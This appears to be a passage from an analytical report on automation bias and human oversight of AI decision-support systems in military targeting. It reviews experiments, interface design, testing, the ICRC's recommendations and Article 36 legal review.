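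Reviewers can also catch more errors by rejecting more of everything. At a 5% error rate, 950 of the 1,000 recommendations are right. If wary reviewers reject a tenth of those, they lose 95 correct ones. For optional strikes on warehouses, stopping another 30 errors may justify that loss. It would not justify dismissing 95 correct warnings that a target had civilians inside.

### The nine-country study

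Experiments can separate good reliance from bad more easily than accident reports can, because the researchers know which advice was wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used features such as tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

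Participants began with five practice rounds, without time pressure and with feedback on each answer. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right.

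People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in the subject, which Horowitz and Kahn measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

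If the researchers are right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers rely on it too much. The study does not establish this, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, without teaching them anything. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the upper end of the curve depends on few people. The researchers also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve describes reliance more than bias.

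On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two options. For someone who is guessing, taking advice from a well-tested adviser is sensible. Participants who got every practice round right did change their answers less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than those who got every one wrong (over 25%).

### The West Point experiment

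Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. The course director emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 participants in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

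Their main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. It includes 516 trials by cadets and 1,592 by the public. A separate analysis covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
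| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right, share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and third rows describe the same error with different denominators. The AI's advice was right in about half of all trials, and following it in those trials could not lead to a mistake. Excluding them roughly doubles the error rates. The adjusted estimates have 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

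Kahn and colleagues also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, but the second row shows almost no difference. They treat that row as evidence that people in both groups dismissed good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. That reading is doubtful, because anyone who kept their first answer counted as rejecting the advice, possibly even when the AI agreed with them. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests they included others. If 702 people complete five easier rounds each and receive AI advice in 45% of them, they produce about 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the first answer, and this is almost exactly the number analysed.

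The 45% therefore seems to include people who were right from the start, heard advice that agreed with them and sensibly kept their answer, so real aversion was probably much rarer. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%. Cadets therefore had less need to switch, and the measure may hide a difference between the groups.

Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Neither testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is a good habit as long as the description is true. In the experiment, the advice was right about half the time either way, so the description carried no information.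 A force that wrongly told its officers a system was well tested would mislead those who paid most attention to testing.

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. Their adjusted analysis gives some reason for doubt, because AI background had no significant relationship with following wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for it. West Point selects its students, and a future officer may take an aircraft-identification task more seriously than someone filling in an online survey. Either difference could produce the result without any effect of training.

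The experiment has other limits. The cadets averaged about 23 years old, and officers who approve strikes are usually older and more experienced. A wrong answer had no real consequences, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for the complacency that builds up over months of reliable service. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the spread of chatbots between those years may have changed how people react to a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task requires no knowledge of AI. The experiment also measured only errors of commission. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not see whether people missed things when the machine gave no advice.

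### What senior officers say they trust

Evidence about more senior officers mostly concerns their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as precision, autonomy, regulation and the number of civilians killed. The survey produced nearly 100 usable responses. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes these officers as a convenience sample, so they do not represent the US military as a whole.

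On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems that put the most civilians at risk, while international regulation raised trust. These preferences contradict the idea that officers will defer to any machine. One respondent wanted precision above 95% for strike systems that left no human to hold accountable.

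However, the survey involved no observation of anyone using an AI-DSS. An officer may sincerely value precision and still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift. The officers also trusted AI more when a person oversaw it, but that person may check less carefully if everyone around them trusts the system.

### Measuring reliance in service

A commander cannot learn from these studies how well a particular unit checks the system it uses. A force can find out by inserting test cases with known answers into the unit's normal queue. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. For an AI-DSS, a test case might be an old recommendation that investigators later proved wrong, with the place and names changed. The reviewer should not be able to tell the test case from real work, and a technical block must prevent it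 from reaching a weapon.

The tests need both correct and incorrect recommendations to measure how often reviewers reject good output and how often they catch errors. If every recommendation were wrong, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. To measure how often reviewers miss what the software omits, some cases should contain a danger it has failed to flag, such as a clinic beside the target.

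Test errors should also resemble the errors the system makes in practice. A recommendation based on an outdated building record, like the one in Minab, is a more useful test than one that places a rocket store in the middle of a lake, which anyone would reject. This holds only if a reviewer who looked could find evidence that the record was out of date.

An approval rate is easy to collect, but by itself it shows little about whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two units each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and both approve 95%. One unit may have rejected exactly the 50 wrong ones. The other may have rejected 50 at random, and so probably caught only two or three of the errors. Extreme rates are more informative. If a unit approved every one of several thousand recommendations from a fallible system, that would be a strong reason to suspect over-reliance.

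Test cases have a statistical problem of their own, because a small number of them gives only a rough answer. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 wrong test cases, the estimated catch rate is 80%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 69% and 91%. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, between about 5 and 15 of them would get through. If the same reviewers caught only 35 of 50 errors six months later, the drop could be due to chance. Halving the margin of error, from about 11 points to 5.5, would require four times as many cases, or 200.

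If 20 reviewers share 1,000 targets in a day, each has 14.4 minutes per target over a 12-hour shift. At that rate, 50 test cases would take one reviewer a whole shift. Giving each of the 20 reviewers ten wrong cases would provide the 200 needed for a reasonable estimate of the unit's catch rate. But ten cases give little information about any one reviewer, so a commander should not use them to decide who is careless.

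Testing may also make reviewers more alert, either because they know that some cases are tests or because they see errors more often. That would fit Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make fewer mistakes with automation whose accuracy varies. The measured catch rate would then hold only while the tests continued. This would make it harder for researchers to learn how reviewers behave without tests, but it would give commanders a good reason to keep testing.

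### Evidence on training

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration says states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. There is much less evidence about which training achieves this.

The Patriot case provides the longest record of an attempt to correct over-reliance. According to Hawley, training before 2003 emphasised rote drills, and crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly. After that year's friendly-fire shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to the training and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or refute its classification of an aircraft. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

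But the courses did not become much longer, and routine reassignments still moved operators out of the job before they were truly proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. This is one insider's account, with no comparison group, but it suggests that crews learned to recognise the specific problems that had misled earlier crews without learning to spot new ones.

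Hawley recommends long, hands-on practice with difficult cases so that crews learn when they can trust the system. He also warns that more automation usually calls for more training. To intervene well, operators need to understand how the machine reaches its conclusions, but they get less practice at the task because the machine does the routine work. Simulators help only partly, because the rare and extreme situations in which operators most need to intervene are also the hardest to reproduce.

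Wood and Rebera also favour training people's judgement over giving them more rules, but for a different reason. They argue that a good officer's ability to see what a situation requires cannot be reduced to a rulebook or fully expressed in numbers. They add that judgement may be a finite resource, which implies that a force should save it for cases that need it. Their argument is philosophical and does not show that any particular training course works. The share of errors an officer catches does not measure everything they mean by judgement, but an officer who regularly misses errors that the available evidence would reveal lacks some of it.

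A force that already uses test cases could evaluate training with little extra work. It could give a new course to a random half of its review teams and compare their results with those of the other half. The comparison should wait until several months after the course, because new habits fade. The force should also count the correct recommendations that each group rejects, since a course could help teams catch more errors merely by making them suspicious of every recommendation.

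## What operators need to see on the screen

An officer with good training and half an hour to spare can still do little with a recommendation like this one:

> Building W-14: rocket store. Confidence 0.87. Expected civilian deaths: 0. Strike recommended for 14:00.

The officer can't tell where the label came from, how old it is, what 0.87 measures or whether anything contradicts it. The ICRC asks developers to present information coherently, without overwhelming users so much that they disengage, and to let users challenge the output. It also wants users to know how current the underlying data is.

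Every detail that helps an officer challenge a recommendation also adds to what the officer has to read. A reasonable compromise is to put whatever could change the decision on the first screen and keep the original reports one click away. Busy people often don't click, so the first screen has to include the best evidence against the recommendation.

### The same recommendation, rewritten

The table rewrites the recommendation for W-14 using invented data. It is 11:00 on 9 May, three hours before the planned strike.

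| Element | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Claim | W-14 probably held rockets on 3 May. Not assessed: whether they are still there, and whether the building is a lawful target. |
| Sources and dates | Intercepted call, 2 May: a speaker mentions "the goods at the mill". Drone video, 3 May: men unload long crates from two lorries. Informant, 4 May: rockets at the mill (may have heard this from the same caller). |
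| Uncertainty | Score 0.87. Investigators later checked 200 buildings in this region that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and found weapons in 124 (62%). |
| Evidence against | Photograph posted online, 7 May: people queue with sacks at what looks like the east door. Nobody has confirmed the location. |
| Gaps | No images since 3 May. No source has seen inside. No usable casualty estimate, because the figure of zero assumes an empty industrial building. |
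| Alternatives | The crates held something else; the rockets have left; the building now distributes food. A drone could film the east door by 13:00. |
| Ways to contest | Dispute a fact, request the drone, or refuse. A dispute goes to the duty analyst and holds the strike until the analyst answers. |

Most officers who read this version would request the drone, since it would arrive before the planned strike and could show whether civilians are queuing outside. The rewrite requires someone to have gone back and checked those 200 earlier buildings, but it doesn't require better sensors or a better model.

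### How each element can mislead

"Probably held rockets on 3 May" is a better label than "rocket store", which sounds like a permanent fact about a building. The date prompts operators to ask what has happened since. Readers disagree about how likely "probably" is, so the label also needs the probability in figures beside it.

The interface should group reports by origin so that operators don't mistake repeated reports for independent corroboration. W-14 has three sources, but if the informant was repeating what the caller said, only two are independent. The interface should also show the dates of the observations, for the reasons the strike on the school in Minab made clear.

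The score is probably the easiest element to misread. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a study of software that detects AI-written essays, notes that a figure such as 87% looks precise and authoritative even to people who know the tool can be wrong. The figure may also anchor their judgement before they read the essay. For W-14, the track record of 62% is more informative than the score, although with 200 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 69%. The record may also be biased, because it covers only the buildings investigators managed to check.

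A score and a probability can differ much more when the software is assessing people. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 adults in a district are fighters, and the software flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of everyone else. It flags 900 fighters and 1,980 other people, so only 31% of those it flags are fighters. An officer who knows that the software "detects 90% of fighters" could easily assume that each flagged person is 90% likely to be a fighter.

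The probability that someone is a fighter, even if correct, is different from the probability that they are a lawful target, because a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack. The screen should therefore show what the number is a probability of and leave the legal conclusion to the commander.

An empty box for contrary evidence can mean that analysts searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched. A useful entry would be "no school or clinic within 300 metres on three maps, checked this morning". The photograph of the food queue could also be an enemy deception, which is a reason to send the drone, but the photograph should still appear on the screen.

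The alternatives on the screen should include waiting, looking again and doing nothing, along with other explanations of the evidence. A list of only three kinds of bomb implies that someone has already decided to attack.

Letting operators contest an output has little value if the strike goes ahead before anyone reviews the objection. Approval and refusal should also take about the same effort, because tired officers have a reason to approve if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification. The system should record both choices, which would help the ICRC's proposed after-action reviews of how users responded to outputs and prompts.

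### Why an explanation can raise misplaced trust

Developers often try to make an output easier to challenge by adding an explanation. For W-14, the interface might outline the crates in the drone video and list "long crates" and "night unloading" as the main reasons for the score. The officer sees long crates in the video and feels the claim is confirmed. But the explanation only shows what the score depended on and contains no evidence about what was in the crates.

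*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, summarises research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. By that standard, a link to the relevant twenty seconds of video is a better explanation than a list of forty weighted features, which would take longer to check than studying the building directly.

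Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. They list no effect for explanations based on similar examples, explanations based on the features behind an output, or displays of the AI's uncertainty. They also note that an explanation can be wrong when the answer is right, and vice versa.

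Removing uncertainty from targeting screens because of this review would be a mistake. Each of those verdicts relies on one to three studies, and 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people. In 20 of the 22, participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may already have protected them and left the displays little to add. An officer still needs to know how uncertain a claim is in order to decide what to check. The results are a reason not to rely on the display as the only safeguard.

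### Deciding before seeing the advice

A displayed answer can mislead experts even when they are looking at the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

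One remedy is to hide the suggestion until the user has recorded a judgement. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the twelve recommendations were misleading, and everyone could revise their first answer.

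When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was good, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other group. That difference could be due to chance (0.60 to 1.13), but the study was not designed to show that judging first does no harm when the advice is good.

The possible loss of accuracy when the recommendation is right matters because a fielded system should be right far more than half the time. Suppose officers who see the recommendation first reach the correct answer in 50% of cases when it is wrong and 80% when it is right. Applying Yan's two odds ratios, officers who judge first would score about 66% and 77%. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, they would catch about 8 more errors but get about 32 more cases wrong when the recommendation is right.

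An interface could hide target nominations until the officer has made an initial judgement but show warnings about civilians immediately, because missing a warning usually does more harm than delaying a strike.

Hiding the software's answer is harder in targeting than in a classroom. An officer who finds W-14 in the review queue already knows the software flagged it, even if the screen hides the label. The first judgement would be independent only if the queue also included buildings the software did not flag. Adding one unflagged building for every flagged one would double the work, but adding one for every ten might be enough to stop officers from assuming that every case is a target.

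Long use of a system may also make an officer's judgement less independent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* builds on earlier experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. In the paper's own experiments, which used images of tissue samples, warning people about AI error reduced this effect. A warning is easy to add, but operators will probably stop noticing it within weeks if it appears on every screen.

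### Required checks and selective prompts

Hiding the advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Aviation checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine are older examples. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong than when they were given ordinary AI explanations. For W-14, the interface could keep the approval button inactive until the officer has written what else the crates might have contained.

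In the same research, the steps that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. An officer who resents the question about crates can type "n/a" every time it appears. Too many interruptions can also add mental load and make people worse at the task.

Forcing functions do not always work, either. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. That task resembles targeting more closely than most in this literature, because participants judged from incomplete records whether a person was dangerous. Raees and Papangelis do list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that helped, but again based on very few studies.

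If the interface requires a second opinion on W-14, it should show the second reviewer the evidence without the first reviewer's decision. A second review doubles the work, so a force would probably have to reserve it for certain cases.

Requiring a check on every target also takes a lot of time. If reviewers need three minutes to answer a mandatory question about each target, 1,000 targets take 50 hours, or about a fifth of a 12-hour shift for twenty reviewers.

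Selective prompts take less time. The interface could ask the question only when homes are nearby, the latest image is old, sources disagree or no casualty estimate exists. Suppose these rules produce a prompt for 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 right ones. Answering all 125 prompts would take just over six hours.

About three-quarters of those prompts would still be unnecessary, and people who keep seeing needless alerts learn to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. It is unclear what rate of needless prompts would lead officers to do this, and the rate probably varies with workload. A force could record how often each type of prompt leads an officer to open a source or change a decision, then rewrite or remove the ones that almost never do.

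The other 20 wrong recommendations produce no prompt, and an officer may assume that means they are sound. The screen should therefore list the rules the system applied.

The ICRC recommends that forces preserve "tactical patience" by slowing down at certain points in planning. Selective prompts are one way to choose those points. They work only if the officer is allowed to wait, since a question that appears forty seconds before a deadline mostly adds stress.

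### When a language model writes the summary

The table for W-14 keeps each fact separate. A language model would more likely turn the same reports into a paragraph:

> Multiple sources indicate that W-14 is in use as a rocket store. Some civilian activity has been reported in the area.

Each phrase in this invented summary has some basis in the reports, but the summary as a whole is badly misleading. "Multiple sources" may be one caller counted twice. "Is in use" presents evidence from early May as current. "Some civilian activity" obscures the possibility that the building itself is being used to feed people. The summary also omits that nobody has seen inside, and a reader could not detect that omission from the summary alone.

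Claude already does this kind of work in the US version of the Maven Smart System, according to press reports. NATO said in 2026 that its own version had reached full technical operational capability and supports models from companies such as Mistral AI and Meta.

There is less evidence about how fluent text affects readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than an output deserves, but says the studies it identified did not test this directly. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* says a fluent explanation may seem credible even when its reasoning is weak. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper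 from the think tank cep, says language models have produced overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

Sampling the original reports is a weak safeguard. If one of 40 reports contradicts the summary, an analyst who reads four at random has a 10% chance of finding it. It is better for someone other than the author of the summary, or a separate tool, to search all 40 for mentions of food, families, schools and clinics, and for any report that gives a different use for the building. Asking the model to check its own summary is less reliable because it may miss the same thing twice.

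Each sentence in the summary should link to the passage that supports it, and a fixed section should state where sources disagree and which questions no report answers. Because this section always appears, the reader can see when it is empty. The links also need checking, since a linked report may be real but not support the sentence.

*AI Watchdog* cites work in which users became better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when the interface broke it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. With a similar interface for an intelligence summary, the officer could remove the informant's report and see which claims about W-14 still had support.

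### Design methods from TNO and NATO

Which of these features a system needs depends on who uses it and for what. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for choosing them, developed at the Dutch research institute TNO. Designers repeat its three phases as they learn more.

During analysis, designers establish who makes decisions that affect human values, what they know at the time and how much pressure they are under. The designers write scenarios, including ones in which things go wrong, and go through them with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to find where values conflict. For W-14, one such conflict is over whether to strike at 14:00 or wait for the drone.

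In the design phase, they can keep the technology out of certain settings or choose from "team design patterns", reusable ways to divide work between people and machines. In one pattern, decision support, a person and a machine carry out a morally sensitive task together. In another, the machine only recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and hands it to a person, much as a selective prompt does. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest using explanations to prevent too much or too little trust, which looks optimistic given the experiments above.

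Designers evaluate whether people felt in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later considered the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

TNO tried the method with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where there had been an explosion in a block of flats. They worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots that searched for victims and gathered intelligence. Several soldiers said control was important but should not increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robots' actions. They felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot out of sight was doing. In response, the designers added requirements to limit communication and to show each robot's location and activity.

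The trial involved only eight people, and they worked with a robot rather than a targeting screen. It also collected opinions, and a soldier can feel in control while approving a mistake. Still, the complaint about workload matches what users say about forcing functions, and the complaint about the unseen robot would apply equally to software that drops reports without listing them.

A NATO research group, HFM-330, worked on turning human control into requirements that engineers can test. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, summarises the group's approach. It divides human control into six dimensions: freedom of choice, ability to influence the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. Each dimension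 has a draft requirement with a placeholder in square brackets. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act.

Each project has to set its own requirements. For the W-14 screen, a requirement might be that trained officers can state the age of the newest evidence and name the strongest evidence against the claim within 60 seconds, in 19 cases out of 20. Developers can build to that standard, and testers can check whether the screen meets it. But whoever sets the numbers decides how much control is enough, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose very lenient ones, so officers and legal advisers should help set them.

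Boardman and McNeish also warn that people who control each system separately can lose control when the systems are connected. An analyst may see a track record of 62%, a photograph of people with sacks and no images since 3 May. If the link to the commander's platform carries only the label, the coordinates and the score, the commander sees "rocket store, 0.87". The requirement to show this information has to apply to the last screen before approval.

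## Testing, legal review and limits on use

A rule that officers must see the age of the newest evidence has little effect unless someone tests whether they see it. A force must also establish whether it can lawfully use a system, and for which tasks. The ICRC's 16 recommendations on AI decision support systems cover these steps.

### The ICRC's 16 recommendations

The ICRC attached the recommendations to its 11 April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The first is a guiding principle, the next seven concern design, development and review, and the last eight concern use.

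| No. | Subject | Addressed to | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserving human control and judgement | States and parties to conflicts | Must |
| 2 | Interfaces that users can follow and challenge | Developers | Should |
| 3 | Reliable data that represents the setting, including its civilians | Developers and users | Should |
| 4 | Reducing bias, for example by gender, ethnicity or disability | Developers and users | Should |
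| 5 | Realistic testing | Developers | Should |
| 6 | Re-testing after changes or poor results | Developers | Should |
| 7 | Legal review | States | Must; "should consider" for a wider group of systems |
| 8 | Systems designed to protect civilians | States and developers | Should |
| 9 | Deciding whether to use an AI-DSS for a task at all | Users and armed forces | Should; "must never" for nuclear command and control |
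| 10 | Keeping AI-DSS outputs out of weapons that attack people autonomously | No one in particular | Must not |
| 11 | Doctrine and operating procedures | States | Need to |
| 12 | User training | Armed forces | Should |
| 13 | Checking all sources reasonably available | Users | Must |
| 14 | Detention | States and detaining authorities | Must; "should" for direct contact with detainees |
| 15 | Tactical patience | Armed forces | Should |
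| 16 | After-action reviews, and suspending faulty systems | Users | Should |

The ICRC calls the list preliminary and incomplete, and it is not binding by itself. Some items restate what the ICRC believes the law already requires, such as the rule that people must make legal determinations, while others are advice. Every recommendation that names developers uses "should", probably because IHL binds states and the people who fight for them, and applies to software companies mostly through their governments.

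The ICRC leaves testing to developers, which is a weakness because a company with a contract to win has reasons to choose easy tests. Human Rights Watch complains that armed forces already use AI before anyone can test it reliably and independently. An armed force could reduce the problem by having its own testers repeat the most important trials with cases the developer has never seen.

### Testing with civilians, deception and real users

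The ICRC wants developers to test an AI-DSS in conditions that resemble war, including an enemy who deceives and civilians who react to the fighting. Testing the system that flagged building W-14 as a rocket store in this way might take four steps.

Testers would start with old cases in which investigators later established what a building contained, to find out how often the software is wrong and on which buildings. They would then add cases with civilians present, because in wartime people sleep in warehouses and flee along the same roads as military lorries. A model trained on peacetime images might also flag a mill because many lorries are delivering flour. Next, a separate team would play the enemy, using decoy crates and disguised vehicles. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software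 mistakes it for a military transport.

Finally, officers from the unit that will use the system would work through a normal queue of cases, some containing errors, at the end of a long shift. The most useful result of the whole exercise is the number of errors that remain after their review, which a developer who stops after the first step cannot know.

A good average can also hide failure in particular conditions. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that its accuracy fell to roughly 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so these figures are no guide to Maven's accuracy today. Stanley and Cooper's public statements about Maven in 2026 concerned its speed. But the drop in snow still shows why a force that fights in winter needs to test its systems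 in winter conditions.

Proving that errors are rare takes a very large number of cases. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need 3,000 cases in a row without an error. To show this separately for summer, winter, night, cities and open country, they need 15,000. Simulated cases count only as far as the simulation resembles the war, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another. For some conventional software, engineers can instead prove mathematically how it will behave, but such methods are hard to apply to systems that produce probabilities.

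Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, suggest "shadow testing", in which the system runs during a real operation but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. Experts compare the output with what happened afterwards, and then adjust, adopt or discard the system. Testers don't have to simulate civilians or deception, since both are real.

Shadow testing doesn't test users, because the system's output is hidden from them. Testers can also check that output only for places that somebody later investigated. Collecting data on people can already violate their privacy, so Hackett and Comninos seem to go too far in thinking that shadow testing carries no risk to the rights of the people involved. And if the hidden output is a correct warning that a target is a school, people could die because the commander never saw it. A force would do better to pass such warnings to someone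 who can stop a strike.

### Do developers skip safety engineering?

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill people. For such systems, they normally set requirements, design to meet them, and check the result at each stage before anyone uses the system. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that developers of AI-DSS do not follow this process. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and colleagues have made a similar criticism.

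Assaad and Dorsey blame the growing role of technology companies that are used to releasing a product quickly and fixing it with updates. Mistakes in a photo app do little harm before they are fixed, but mistakes in a targeting system can kill civilians. Assaad and Dorsey accept that engineers must adapt the old methods of testing to AI, but reject the argument that AI's complexity makes those methods obsolete.

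Their evidence comes mostly from reports about Gaza, and it is weaker on how the systems were built than on how officers used them. They concede that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal legal review, and that the volume of targets and the pace of use are the greater difficulty. Outsiders would need the test records to judge the engineering.

Slow development is also dangerous. The replacement for the US target database is years late, and an outdated record contributed to the strike on the Minab school. The need for careful testing is therefore also a reason to pay for enough testers. It does not justify leaving a bad system in place while a better one waits to be tested.

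### Re-testing after changes

The ICRC asks developers to re-test a system when its intended use changes, when a modification alters its function or effects, or when experience in a conflict shows it is not performing as expected. Developers should also record for users the limits of their tests, for instance that they have tried a system only in simulation.

A system can get worse even when none of these events is obvious. The ICRC also points out in the same submission that training data can lose its value soon after fighting begins, because each side tries to do what the other doesn't expect. If an enemy stops moving rockets in long crates and starts using flour lorries, neither the software nor its purpose has changed. The force will notice the problem only if someone compares the software's outputs with what troops find. Re-testing at fixed intervals would catch some of these failures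 sooner than waiting for bad results.

Frequent updates can outpace testing. If a company issues a version every two weeks and a full test takes six weeks, three newer versions will exist by the time the test is finished. One option is to run a fixed set of cases on every version, which can be done within hours, and reserve the full test for larger changes.

The total score on a test set isn't enough to judge an update, because a version that is more accurate overall can still make new errors. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 2,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 90 wrong, but 60 of those 90 are cases the old version got right. An officer who has spent a year learning where the old version fails will now look for errors in the wrong places. Developers should tell users which kinds of case have become worse, even when the average has improved.

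### Does legal review cover software that only advises?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, buys or adopts the new item. Klonowska's *Article 36* (2020) finds it unclear whether the duty extends to decision support that contains no weapon, because the Protocol doesn't define a weapon, a means or a method.

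The ICRC's test for legal review is whether the AI-DSS forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which a force designs or expects to use one. Software that nominates buildings for missile strikes clearly meets this test. A tool that estimates civilian casualties, or a language model that summarises target files, presumably does too. The ICRC adds that states should consider reviewing every AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

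Buchan reaches a similar conclusion by interpreting the word "means". Many lawyers now accept that a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" qualify because they help people find targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify.

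The United States takes a narrower view. It reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. A 1979 US Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and those necessary components that have a direct injuring or damaging effect. A stand-alone platform that sends recommendations to a person seems to fall outside that definition. The Netherlands and Switzerland would include a targeting sensor that is a critical component of a missile system. Their approach covers some software but probably not a separate intelligence platform.

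A narrow definition is easy to apply and spares lawyers from reviewing routine software such as spreadsheets. But it can cover a missile while exempting the software used to choose its target. At the other extreme, a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2022) proposes reviewing "technologies of warfare" in general, which, taken literally, could include weather forecasts.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja propose asking what a system does and whether international law regulates that function, which is more practical than arguing over whether the system is a "means" of warfare. Under this approach, a terrain map needs little review when drivers use it to avoid mud, but much more when planners use it to find out whether anyone lives near a target.

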